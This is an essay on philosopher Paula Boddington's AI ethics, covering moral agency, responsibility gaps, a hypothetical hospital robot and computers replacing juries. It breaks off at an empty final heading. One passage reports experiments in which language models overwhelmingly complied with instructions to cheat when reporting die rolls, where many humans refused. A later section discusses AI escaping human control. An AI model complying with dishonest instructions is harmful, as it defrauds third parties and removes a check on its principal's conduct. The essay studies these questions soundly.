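# Paula Boddington on human values, responsibility and agency in AI

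## Who Boddington is and where her argument starts

Paula Boddington is a British philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine, genomics and artificial intelligence (AI). Her central claim about AI is that people must not hand their moral agency over to machines. She also argues that AI has to serve many human values besides accuracy and speed, and that people who rely on it too heavily may lose the judgment they need to control it. She tends to argue from particular situations, such as a robot on a hospital ward, a computer that replaces a jury, and a machine that makes moral decisions or advises on them.

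### From genomics to AI

Boddington studied philosophy and psychology at Keele, then philosophy at Oxford, and later took a master's degree in the legal side of medical practice at Cardiff, according to Lofthouse's (2018) profile for Oxford's alumni, *Rage for and Against the Machine*. She held posts at Bristol, Cardiff, Oxford and the Australian National University, and published *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research* in 2012. In the University of Oxford interview *Making artificial intelligence ethical*, she calls the move from medical technology to AI "a short step".

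That step took her to Oxford's computer science department and a project on codes of ethics for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, funded the project through a grant programme backed by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge*, puts the recommended grant at $125,000 and names Wooldridge, then head of the department, as its lead. The plan in the application was to start developing a code by learning from medicine, and to test the lessons on medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. By July 2016 the aim was more modest. Boddington (2016), in *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, told a workshop in New York that the project would work out what such codes are for and why they are hard to produce, rather than write a code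 as such.

The main result was a short book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Boddington, 2017). Its central claim is that AI forces people to reconsider some fundamental questions in ethics. In 2023 she published *AI Ethics: A Textbook*, a book of more than 500 pages that grew out of her teaching on a master's course. By then she was Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare at the University of West London, where she worked with a group that studies the hospital care of people with dementia. Her most recent work is a chapter on what AI ethics can learn from older branches of ethics, in a 2026 volume of paired debates.

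When Lofthouse asked her to define AI, Boddington said it meant any situation in which technology acts on behalf of humans, replacing them or extending their reach, in thought, action or decision. Much of her ethics consists in distinguishing between replacing people and extending their reach.

### Agency, responsibility and alignment

Agency is the capacity to decide and act for one's own reasons. Moral agency is the capacity to notice a moral question, judge it, act on the judgment and answer for the act. Someone is responsible for an act or outcome when others can rightly attribute it to them, whether for praise, blame or repair. Answerability is the duty to explain one's conduct to the people it affects and to listen to their response. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

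Suppose a shopper pays for groceries with a ten-pound note and the cashier mistakenly gives her change for a twenty. She exercised agency when she chose what to cook that evening. She exercises moral agency if she notices the extra money, judges that it isn't hers, returns it and stands by what she did. If she keeps it and the cashier has to make up the difference, she is responsible for his loss and ought to repay him. She is also answerable to him, which means she owes him an explanation and has to hear his reply. Suppose she also has a budgeting app designed to save her money. A well-aligned app would leave the extra ten pounds out of its sums, while a badly aligned one would count them as a saving and might suggest going back to the same till in case the mistake is repeated.

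The emphasis on answerability comes from *The ethics of AI and the moral responsibility of philosophers*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine from the 2020 lockdown. Boddington almost certainly wrote it, since its writer helped to organise the same New York workshop. The essay protests against the idea that ethics is a matter of getting the right answer. Even if a machine always gave the correct answer, people would still have a duty to explain themselves to one another and to keep asking whether they were right.

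### Humans as agents, computers as tools

Boddington (2020) states her position most compactly in *AI and moral thinking*, a three-page opinion paper that appeared online in the journal *AI and Ethics* in October 2020. She starts from the claim that humans are agents, and that their agency makes each of them interesting and valuable as an individual, and humanity valuable as a whole. Moral agency is part of this, and she argues that people must not lose it. Computers, including those that run AI, are tools, so in her view they should never diminish human agency and ideally should enlarge it.

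Boddington's model of a good tool is the hammer, which supplies force that a bare hand lacks but still requires some strength and a fair amount of skill from its user. She suggests the speed with which computers share information as a possible counterpart in AI. Many preventable disasters and institutional failures happen because people do not pass on what they know. AI might help with that, although she adds that "communication is no good, if nobody is listening".

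But she argues strongly against building a machine that makes moral decisions for people, mainly because of the importance of moral agency. She also thinks that handing moral decisions over completely is, in a sense, impossible, because whoever chooses to let a machine decide has already made a moral decision and remains responsible for it.

The point about impossibility is sound, but it doesn't rule out delegation. An employer who leaves hiring to a manager also stays responsible, and few people conclude that employers should never delegate. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the worth of people exercising moral judgment themselves, and here she disagrees with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results alone. According to the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, a main question about AI is whether it matters that a human does something and not a machine,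 and a strict consequentialist cares only that the best outcome occurs. A consequentialist could reply that this is no defect in the theory, since perhaps it doesn't matter who or what does it. In her 2020 paper, Boddington asserts the value of agency as a starting point and does not try to prove it to someone who takes that view.

The paper does offer an argument from human weakness. People have long liked to shed responsibility, and Boddington's example is Adam blaming Eve and Eve blaming the serpent. They also interpret the world in their own favour and are easy to manipulate. A machine that can make decisions for them gives them a way to shed responsibility, and one that is good at detecting their emotions can manipulate them. This argument does not depend on her view of what agency is worth in itself, because even a critic who cares only about outcomes has reason to worry about a device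 that makes it easier for people to stop paying attention.

Boddington's own earlier work contains a case that is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on handing decisions over. Her 2016 workshop paper discusses the objection that autonomous weapons deny their victims death at the hands of a morally conscious soldier. She replies that this idealises soldiers, who follow orders in the heat of battle and whose time for full moral reflection was at enlistment. But if a person may settle a moral question in advance and then defer to a chain of command, it is unclear why they may not decide in advance to defer to a machine. The likeliest answer is her exception for soldiers who have reason to think that the chain of command has gone badly wrong and that the rules of war are being broken. They no longer owe obedience. Deference of this kind is tolerable because someone is still watching for such failures.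 This suggests a narrower and probably more defensible rule than "never delegate".

Near the start, the 2020 paper states as fact that computers are tools, but near the end this has become a demand that AI "should be a tool". The factual claim is now in dispute. The 2026 volume that contains her chapter, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, opens with an exchange about it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI is a new form of agency that works without anything like human intelligence, while Sven Nyholm regards it as an open question whether AI systems are agents in any sense that interests philosophers. The editors also mention an AI agent from the company Anthropic that can work autonomously through a whole working day, which an ordinary tool such as a hammer cannot do. If agency requires reasons of one's own,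 a program that pursues somebody else's goal all day may still fall short of it. The demand holds either way, because the more a system does unaided, the more it matters that people keep mastery over it.

### Why alignment is necessary and not enough

Mastery over a tool includes making sure it does what people want, so Boddington fully endorses alignment, as far as it goes. She counts the moral judgments of people subject to an AI system's decisions as well as those of its users. She welcomes both defensive alignment, which aims to avoid disaster or keep a system on track, and alignment that aims to bring benefits.

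She said much the same in 2023, when Warburton asked her in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books* about *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes machines that never assume they know what people want and therefore keep checking. Boddington explains the idea with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom follows its orders literally and causes a catastrophe. Russell's broom would stop and ask whether the apprentice really meant it. She sides with Russell ("I'm on the side of humans") against some people in AI who are not much troubled by the thought of machines replacing humanity.

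She disagrees with Russell about how the machine would find out what people prefer. He suggests that it could observe their behaviour, but she objects that people often act against their own wishes. Someone reaches for another doughnut while wanting, on reflection, to leave it, and an observer who sees only the action will draw the wrong conclusion. She also doubts that value can be reduced to preference, so even a perfect record of what people want might not settle what is good.

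In the 2020 paper, Boddington gives broader reasons for thinking alignment insufficient. Alignment presupposes that people have a clear idea of their moral goals and that those goals stay stable. She has doubts about which values those should be. AI systems also control much of the information that reaches people and can nudge their responses, so habitual use could warp the values the systems are supposed to follow. Taken further, her worry is that a system could match its users' wishes perfectly because it had helped to shape them, and comparing its output with those wishes would not reveal the problem.

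Boddington also doubts that present-day values are final. Attitudes have changed so fast in recent decades, she says, that it would be too much of a coincidence if we were now living in "Peak Moral Times". People ought to control AI, but that raises the question of who controls the people. She concludes that AI ethics must also "align humans with human values", by studying how people notice moral questions, reach judgments and then fail to act on them. Her diagnosis is good, but the paper says little about how to do this beyond recommending better ethics teaching for computing students and a wide public conversation about how people are to flourish. A developer would not learn from it how to tell when a well-aligned system had begun to distort its users' values.

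### What medical ethics offers

Boddington thinks AI ethics can build on earlier work in other fields. AI's problems are often distinctive but not unique, according to the University of Oxford's *Is AI Ethics Special?*, a page on the project's findings. Before most people had heard of machine learning, genomics researchers had to decide how to handle three billion data points per person that were cheap to analyse and share. They also worked in large international networks, where it was already hard to say who was responsible for what.

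In the 2016 paper, Boddington also draws a warning from genomics, where data-sharing rules, however well meant, put researchers at a disadvantage if they lacked the resources to share in return. She saw the same danger in the ethics policy of an AI institute, the IIIM, which would collaborate with civilian researchers only if no more than 15% of their funding in the previous five years had come from the military. Whatever the merits of that policy, it excludes researchers who cannot find other funding.

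Boddington also warns that new techniques change how people see their problems. When Britain's fertility regulator approved mitochondrial transfer, which prevents a mother from passing on a certain kind of genetic disease, it praised the technique for offering the chance of a healthy child. Women at risk of this could already have had a healthy child through surrogacy or a donated egg. The praise made sense only if a child of one's own must carry the mother's nuclear DNA, an assumption the regulator had not argued for. Boddington expects AI to have the same effect. Once a system can do something, people may come to describe their problems in terms it can handle.

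Medicine also shows what makes a code of ethics work. Doctors do not know everything about the drugs they prescribe, but they know and control enough for others to hold them to account. Professional codes rest on that assumption, as she told Davey (2017) in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*. She also credits citizens' groups that monitor medicine closely and "maverick" doctors who question its ultimate purpose. The assumption of control is weaker in AI, because a system may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Where developers cannot guarantee control, she asks them at least to tell people how much they know and don't know, and what the risks are.

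### Where medical ethics runs out

The 2020 paper identifies two points where the medical model does not fit AI, one of which is the idea of benefit. Medicine aims at health, which is plainly good even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it, but AI has no such single aim because its applications reach into every area of life. Asking whether AI is beneficial therefore means asking what kind of lives people wish to live, and they have to answer while AI is already changing how they act and think.

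Others have independently drawn the contrast between medicine and AI. In *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*, the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe observes that medical matters touch most lives only at particular moments, and he uses this to separate AI from the technologies bioethicists usually study. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, adds that doctors have long-standing obligations to their patients, whereas AI developers may answer only to shareholders. Still, Boddington's version is a little too neat. The mavericks she admires dispute what medicine is for, so its aim cannot be wholly settled. The difference is large, but it is one of degree. Doctors argue about the limits of one recognised good and what should be given up for it, while people who argue about AI must first decide which goods are at stake.

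The other place is autonomy, the ability to govern one's own choices. Boddington notes that one can tell the history of medical ethics as a growing effort to protect patients' autonomy from the power of doctors. In that history, it is clear whose autonomy is under threat and from whom. With AI, people have to ask what it means to call a machine autonomous and how to respond if it is. They also have to ask what happens to their own autonomy when they rely on it. A rule designed to protect a patient from a doctor does not help much when someone willingly and gradually gives up control to a device with no interests of its own.

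This is why the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine is so scathing about "tired old frameworks" borrowed from bioethics. It criticizes the habit of listing four principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) and adding others as needed. The complaint is that the principles name difficult ideas without explaining them, not that they are false. Autonomy was already a difficult idea in medicine, and in AI it is one of the main things in question.

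Her 2026 chapter, "What Can AI Ethics Learn from Medical Ethics, Bioethics, and Animal Ethics?", returns to the comparison. The volume pairs it with a chapter by Thomas Grote, a philosopher at Tübingen who works on the reliability and fairness of machine learning, especially in medicine. According to the introduction by Nyholm and colleagues, Boddington argues that long-established fields of practical ethics offer useful resources for AI and help to show why it raises particularly difficult questions. They describe Grote as largely sceptical that bioethics can guide AI ethics on method, because he thinks ethical issues in AI have a different structure.

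The editors' summary gives the conclusions but not the reasoning behind them, so a reader has to judge how far apart Boddington and Grote are largely from Boddington's earlier work. That work suggests they are closer than the pairing implies. She had already conceded that benefit and autonomy do not carry over intact from medicine to AI. Grote's doubt is about method, and it counts against adopting the procedures of bioethics unchanged, which Boddington has never recommended. She uses medicine more like a control case, to show what a working professional ethics depends on and therefore what is missing when a machine is involved. Structural differences between the two fields need not undermine this use, because it relies on their differences as much as on their similarities.

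## A robot on a hospital ward: who is responsible when a machine takes over a task

In a short commentary about a hospital ward, Boddington looks most closely at what happens when a machine replaces a person. She wrote it in response to the Principles of Robotics, five rules for people who design, build and use robots. Academics and other experts drew up the rules in September 2010 at a retreat organised by two British funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

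*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) contrasts its five rules for how people should behave with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots. Under rule 2, humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law as far as practicable. Under rule 3, robots are products, which their makers should design to be safe and secure. Rule 5 requires each robot to have a named person who is legally responsible for it. The other two rules restrict robot weapons and designs that deceive vulnerable users.

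In April 2016 a workshop in Sheffield re-examined the Principles with the help of fourteen commentaries. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the participants agreed unanimously that the Principles needed amending. In one of the commentaries, *EPSRC principles of robotics*, Boddington (2017) accepts that only humans are responsible and asks what follows when a robot starts working among them.

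### The robot that helps patients drink

Hospital patients often become dehydrated, especially if they are elderly or frail, and dehydration can leave them confused. Sometimes this happens because they cannot reach a drink or manage the cup. Boddington imagines a robotic system that helps them drink and works perfectly. It never gives a patient too much, spills a drink or scalds anyone.

Because patients now drink more, some wet the bed more often. Staff may respond by fitting catheters, and some patients may become incontinent in hospital, which they rarely recover from. These patients may then need specialist accommodation, and they wait for it in beds that other people need. Others get up to go to the toilet, fall and injure themselves. All these harms arise because the robot does its job well, and Boddington thinks the problem is worst when a robot is particularly effective.

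The robot is imaginary, though she cites nursing and geriatric research on continence and falls. A robot that only gives drinks separates drinking from the rest of the patient's care. An unusually diligent human assistant who gave patients as much to drink would leave them needing the toilet just as often, but would also be there to hear them say so and could come back half an hour later to check.

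Boddington concludes from this case that what counts as safe depends on how people describe the task. She compares it to an invitation to a picnic on a sunny day. A guest who knows nothing more will worry about sunburn and may arrive in swimwear and sunscreen. If the picnic is a televised diplomatic event in the White House Rose Garden, the guest has guarded against the wrong danger. The robot is safe if its task is to give water without spilling it, but it may not be if the task is to get the patient home in good health. Consumer law already requires products to be fit for purpose, so someone has to establish what the purpose is. On a ward, even the staff may not be able to state it fully.

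She also wants "safety" to cover the protection of social, psychological, moral and even aesthetic values. This stretches the word a long way, since a manufacturer can test whether a robot scalds people, but nobody can certify that it disturbs no value at all. Her own example requires people to look for harm away from the bedside and long after the drink, but it doesn't need the wider definition, because falls and lasting incontinence are physical harms by any definition.

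### Where the duties go

Her other conclusion starts from rule 2. A health care assistant who helps patients drink is responsible for doing it properly. A robot that replaces her cannot take on that responsibility, because robots are not responsible for anything. Her duties must therefore pass to other people in the hospital, or they will be overlooked. Boddington calls this the displacement of responsibility. A few duties may lapse, such as making sure the assistant gets a tea break, because a robot doesn't need one. But most of what a patient needs from an assistant must still be done.

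When a robot takes over a task, people also see the work differently. They may start to see a mundane task as technical, or a skilled one as routine because a robot can do it. They may attribute to difficulty with the equipment what they would once have seen as an assistant's carelessness. These changes can alter the relative status of jobs across the ward.

People most easily overlook the duties that nobody wrote down. Helping someone to drink is also a chance to talk, and an assistant's words and body language can show the patient that somebody cares. Boddington regards this as a necessary part of care because treating people well helps them heal. But staff on lower grades often do this work, and senior managers may not notice it and formal audits may not record it. A hospital could therefore automate the visible part of the task and unintentionally lose the rest. She recommends that social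 scientists carefully observe wards to find out what actually happens there.

She is open to robots on wards. They might give staff more time for care, and a patient who needs help on the toilet may keep more dignity with a machine because it is not a person. She also notes that hospitals try to duplicate responsibilities so that if one part of the system fails, another can take over. This safeguard only works for tasks that someone has recognised, so a nurse who checks how much a patient drank will not discover that nobody spoke to him all day.

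### One name is not enough

Boddington doubts that a single person can realistically be responsible for a robot in such a setting. This is only partly fair as an objection to rule 5. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars, but add that a designer and a user may share liability when both contributed to a fault. The name on the register gives an injured person somewhere to start. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, has a similar doubt about "the person", since the user, seller and manufacturer all have responsibilities at once and the manufacturer is usually a company.

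The stronger part of her objection is that legal liability usually matters only after someone has noticed a harm and connected it with the robot. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, defends the rule with the example of a car that has smashed into a house. The householder can trace the car's owner through the number plates, and should be able to trace a robot's owner in the same way. This works well for a collision, but with the drinking robot, one patient would need a catheter and another would fall, perhaps on a different shift, and nobody would think of looking up the robot's owner.

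Bryson, who helped to write the Principles, doesn't want robots to be treated as a special case. She thinks a robot's manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool. Otherwise, she fears, corporations and governments could blame robots for their own actions. Boddington agrees that a robot cannot take the blame, but her hospital example shows that duties can be lost even when everybody accepts this and nobody is trying to avoid responsibility.

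Müller mainly objects that the Principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands. Readers may think that obeying the law is optional, while the Principles leave out demands that go beyond it. Boddington makes a related point when she calls rule 3 redundant, because consumer protection law already covers safety. But Müller thinks existing liability rules may well be enough even for difficult cases, whereas Boddington expects that both law and ethics may have to develop.

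In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) raises a more basic challenge by rejecting a premise that Boddington and Bryson share. He thinks the Principles generalise from what most robots are today to what robots must always be. He also expects people to respond to robots as more than tools, even when they are obviously machines. Such responses could matter on a ward even if the premise is true. A lonely patient may become fond of the robot that brings his water, and staff may take this as a reason to visit him less.

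Boddington wants makers and users to test robots together in the places where the robots will work, and to agree where each side's responsibilities begin and end. She also wants makers to stay involved after a sale. In her view, robots should fit national law and also local norms, such as the National Health Service's standards on dignity and person-centred care, or a family's understanding of who does what for an elderly relative at home. She offers no formula for dividing responsibility between maker and user, and says that it depends on the case. But her example shows why neither could predict the falls alone. The maker knows how much more patients are likely to drink, and people on the ward know how many staff are free at three in the morning to take patients to the toilet.

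### Can responsibility run out?

Boddington argued in 2020 that people remain responsible for handing a moral decision to a machine. This applies to the ward too, because deciding that a robot rather than a person will help frail patients is a moral decision. But responsibility for a decision does not automatically extend to everything that follows from it. Suppose the robot learns from experience that patients drink most if it offers them water late at night, when few staff are on duty, and a patient gets up in the dark and breaks a hip. The managers who chose the robot did not choose the late-night offers or the injury.

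The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible in such cases comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

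Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error while in service, so errors are part of how it works and not a defect. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over what happened to be justly held responsible for it, which leaves a responsibility gap.

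In a footnote he concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. For Boddington's argument it is the main point, because people who knowingly install a machine that has to make mistakes in order to learn are responsible for exposing others to those mistakes. In the case of the broken hip, nobody foresaw the late-night drinks, but anyone who lets a machine experiment on frail patients can foresee that it will sometimes try something harmful. When no reasonable inquiry would have revealed the kind of harm that occurs, her argument shows little more than that someone chose to delegate.

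A nurse who specialised in continence could have predicted the trouble with her original drinking robot before it arrived, so the case does not fall into Matthias's gap. Someone could have controlled the outcome, but it was nobody's job. A hospital can make it someone's job without solving any puzzle about learning machines.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap in responsibility even where nobody is at fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he owes the family an account of what he did, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, when an AI system causes harm, the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed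 to it may all have to answer for their part. But there are then too many people to call to account in practice, and it would be unjust to pick out a few.

An opponent can object that the gap leaves nobody to blame, and that an explanation from a blameless person doesn't change this. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would also need somebody to blame. That reply will not satisfy everyone, but it suits Boddington, because answerability matters more to her than punishment. Kiener's dilemma also strengthens her doubt about rule 5, since naming one person is convenient but may be unfair to that person.

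Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, challenges Boddington more directly by arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. If every option is terrible, there may be some value in sparing a person the burden of having chosen. A defender of Boddington could answer that this leaves the people affected worse off, because they no longer have anyone to question.

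Boddington warned in 2017 that people may overlook responsibilities when a robot takes over a task, and insisted in 2020 that responsibility stays with whoever delegated the task. These claims are compatible because being responsible is different from being held responsible. If the hospital's managers bought the robot without asking who would help patients to the toilet, they are responsible for that omission whether or not anyone notices, as the 2020 paper implies. They are held responsible only if someone traces the falls back to their decision and asks them to explain it or put things right. The 2017 warning is about whether other people can see that responsibility. Together the papers imply, though neither quite states, that those who remove a person from a task have a duty to find out which duties went with it and make sure that somebody takes them on.

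### Delegation and dishonesty

Boddington also believes that people are quick to disown responsibility, so they may not accept such a duty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) provide some relevant evidence in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They ran thirteen experiments across four main studies to find out whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them, though not to test Boddington's view.

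In the first study, 597 people played a game of ten die rolls. They earned one US cent per point reported, and nobody else saw the die. Some reported their own rolls. The rest had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported their own rolls | about 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
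| Machine, trained on an example dataset the participant chose | about 50% |
| Machine, with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation voluntary. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their results were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "report six every time" has to admit to herself that she is cheating, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

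This fits Boddington's picture of people who welcome a way to shed responsibility, but doesn't confirm it. The experiments measured requests for dishonesty, and a participant who turned the dial to profit may have felt fully responsible. The stakes were also only a few cents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more. So the vagueness of the instructions probably matters more than whether the agent is a machine. Even so, honesty fell by about twenty percentage points when people had to give the machine explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

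The agents' behaviour is more relevant to her argument. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they could have earned money by complying. The language models, from 2023 and 2024, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Refusing such a request is a good example of a duty that nobody writes into a job description, so an employer who replaces a clerk with a machine may not realise that this also removes a check on the employer's own conduct.

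Other experiments found different effects. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegation made people more cooperative when a group had to avert a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants behaved about as generously when another person had delegated a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. Because that result concerns people on the receiving end of delegation, it provides little evidence about whether delegating makes people dishonest. Together, the experiments give reason to distrust systems that let users ask for a result without having to know how the machine will get it, but they do not support the idea that delegation corrupts people in general.

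### Who controls the humans?

If people can use machines to avoid responsibility, Boddington's question of who controls the humans becomes more pressing. Her essay in The Philosophers' Magazine connects this question with wealth and power. During lockdown, nearly all her information about the outside world came through software produced and managed by "an alarmingly small number of people". She concluded that people who fear a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, are "worrying in the wrong place", because humanity has already lost much control. Matthias has come to a similar view of his own problem, the responsibility gap. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

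The British government now treats loss of control to AI itself as urgent. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham also spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. If people were behind the attack, it is closer to Boddington's concern than to the fear of a machine escaping everyone's control.

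There are still good reasons to take that fear seriously. In 2004 Matthias observed that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them to follow. Both problems get worse as systems become more capable. Prescott warned that people convinced robots are just tools may fail to recognise the early signs of an AI that improves itself. And if nobody can show that today's safety methods will work on stronger systems, developers who build them are taking a risk on everyone's behalf.

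Boddington's remark therefore sets up a false choice. The concentration of power makes a loss of control to AI more dangerous, because if a few companies build the strongest systems, few outsiders can notice that something has gone wrong or stop it. Voters, courts and regulators can take power back from a company, at least in principle, but they might be unable to take it back from a system that had escaped human control. Her question still exposes a weakness in the government's principle, which does not specify which humans should be in control and so would be satisfied even if the executives of a single firm had complete command of a superintelligence.

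## A computer in place of a jury: the values that accuracy leaves out

The hospital robot caused harm because people had described its task too narrowly. In *Moral technology*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Boddington (2019) considers a harder case, in which a machine does its whole official task better than people do. She imagines a computer that analyses all the evidence in a criminal trial and reaches more accurate verdicts than a jury. Jurors take different notes, remember different things and may still disagree after hours of discussion. The computer has none of these problems, but she thinks there would still be reasons to keep the jury.

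The essay opens with a smaller version of the same question. A five-year-old boy is cutting out biscuits badly, so he tells the family robot to take over, then presents the perfect biscuits to his parents as his own. One parent silently thinks he is a little cheat. Boddington says this parent has a point, because how something was done and who did it can matter as well as the result. This matters much more when a court sends someone to prison than when a child makes biscuits.

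### What a jury does besides finding the facts

Boddington's first reason for keeping juries is historical. People struggled for legal reforms and individual rights, and trial by "a jury of one's peers" expresses the worth of the ordinary person. She doesn't develop this reason much, and it fits awkwardly with her emphasis on answerability. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts, so a computer's printed reasoning might explain a verdict better than a jury does. Her best reply is probably that twelve jurors have to justify their views to one another before convicting.

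Juries can also refuse to apply the law, acquitting a clearly guilty defendant because they think a conviction would be unjust. Lawyers call this jury nullification. Boddington points out that such feelings of injustice have led to changes in the law, and that nobody is close to building a machine with "an eye for the underdog" and the courage to defy the legal system. But all-white juries in the American South also used nullification to acquit white men who had killed Black people.

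Nullification also complicates her initial comparison between the computer and the jury. Scoring verdicts by whether the defendant broke the law counts every merciful acquittal as a mistake. Part of the computer's lead could then come from cases in which the jury understood the evidence and chose not to convict.

Her strongest reason is that a jury's judgment is outside the control of powerful people. She quotes the English judge Lord Devlin, who called trial by jury "the lamp that shows that freedom lives". She argues that pooling information undermines this independence. Jurors already pool what they know when they deliberate, but the danger comes from pooling across trials. Each trial has a new jury, so anyone who wants to fix a hundred verdicts has to corrupt a hundred juries, whereas a single change to a program that decides every case would be enough.

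An accuracy score would barely change if a government altered the program to convict innocent opponents. Suppose a country holds 100,000 criminal trials a year, and juries get 90% of verdicts right while the computer gets 95%. Convicting 50 innocent opponents would lower the computer's accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, leaving it still far above the juries'.

Boddington considers the objection that people need independent juries only because people are unreliable, so an accurate computer would remove the need. She replies that it is "utterly utopian" to expect an end to vested interests and imbalances of power. This seems right, because somebody has to write the program, pay for it and update it. Her remedy for wrong verdicts is a fast and accessible appeals system. She accepts that AI might one day assist judges and juries, though she worries that even this could make the law more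 technocratic.

But on the same invented figures, keeping juries for their independence would mean 5,000 more wrong verdicts every year. Some of those verdicts would put innocent people in prison, and appeals would correct only some of the errors. A defender of juries has to say how much of this ordinary injustice to accept as protection against a rarer and more dangerous kind, and Boddington gives no way to work that out.

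### Where pooling helps

She has no such doubts about pooling data from self-driving cars. Her example comes from the engineer Paul Newman, who points out that learning from human drivers' accidents is slow and complex. Other drivers cannot learn directly from each accident, and even the driver involved may learn little or nothing. When an autonomous car crashes, every other autonomous car can get the data immediately. People agree that crashes are bad, and they can count crashes, injuries and near misses. She told Lofthouse that halving road deaths in this way would presumably be a moral good.

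Medicine is an intermediate case between the car and the jury. Boddington welcomes AI that finds details in scans that a doctor would miss, and thinks it works best alongside human skill, since it can also make blatant errors that no human would. But she shares a worry that Danton Char, Nigam Shah and David Magnus of Stanford raised in 2018. If AI becomes the repository of a "collective medical mind", doctors may all end up thinking alike before anyone knows whether their shared view is correct.

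An example with invented figures, which are not Boddington's, shows why this matters. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss it in only 1% of these patients (0.1 × 0.1). If both doctors instead follow one AI system that misses the disease 5% of the time, each makes half as many mistakes, but the second opinion adds nothing, so a patient who sees both is five times as likely to go undiagnosed. Real doctors' mistakes overlap, because some cases are hard for everyone. If the second doctor missed half of the cases that the first had missed, the pair would also miss 5%, and the system would do no harm to patients who see both. A trial that compares the system with one doctor at a time doesn't measure this overlap, so it cannot show whether the system would harm these patients.

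Beyond this worry about accuracy, Boddington adds that a treatment with a lower chance of success may be better for a particular patient. A singer with throat cancer might reasonably refuse the operation with the best survival rate if she would lose her voice, and more data about survival wouldn't show that she was wrong.

People disagree about what counts as hate speech and whether online platforms should remove it. Boddington fears that if platforms adopt automatic filters because they are fast and consistent, this may push the debate between free speech and protection from abuse in one direction before people have properly had it.

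### Can a consequentialist value the jury?

Boddington's complaint in The Philosophers' Magazine that strict consequentialists have no interest in who acts is too hasty when applied to juries, because a consequentialist can count the jury's check on power among its consequences. Courts that a government can control may do far more damage over fifty years than courts that make more honest mistakes. People may also accept a verdict more readily when it comes from their fellow citizens. Boddington's answer to her critic, that vested interests will never disappear, is a prediction about consequences. In her 2017 book, she grants that even consequentialists usually see the point of questions about who acts.

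To see what remains of Boddington's charge, suppose nobody could corrupt the computer, it was more accurate than any jury, and the public was just as content with it. A consequentialist who cares only about well-being would have no reason to keep the jury. Boddington could still say that a defendant ought to face people who know what it is to be punished and who must live with having convicted someone. Other consequentialists could agree with her by counting judgment by one's peers as a good outcome in itself, so the dispute would be about which things are valuable.

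Her charge works better as a warning about measurement. She told Warburton in 2017 that adding up harms and benefits is attractive when a technology is new, because it avoids preconceptions about what is right. But if AI changes how people see themselves and relate to each other, she asked, how could anyone count the harms? A justice ministry could publish the percentage of correct verdicts every year, but it might take decades to learn what a country lost by giving up juries, and by then people might no longer see it as a loss. A careful consequentialist would count both, but a ministry under pressure to cut costs would probably count only the verdicts.

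### One code for everyone

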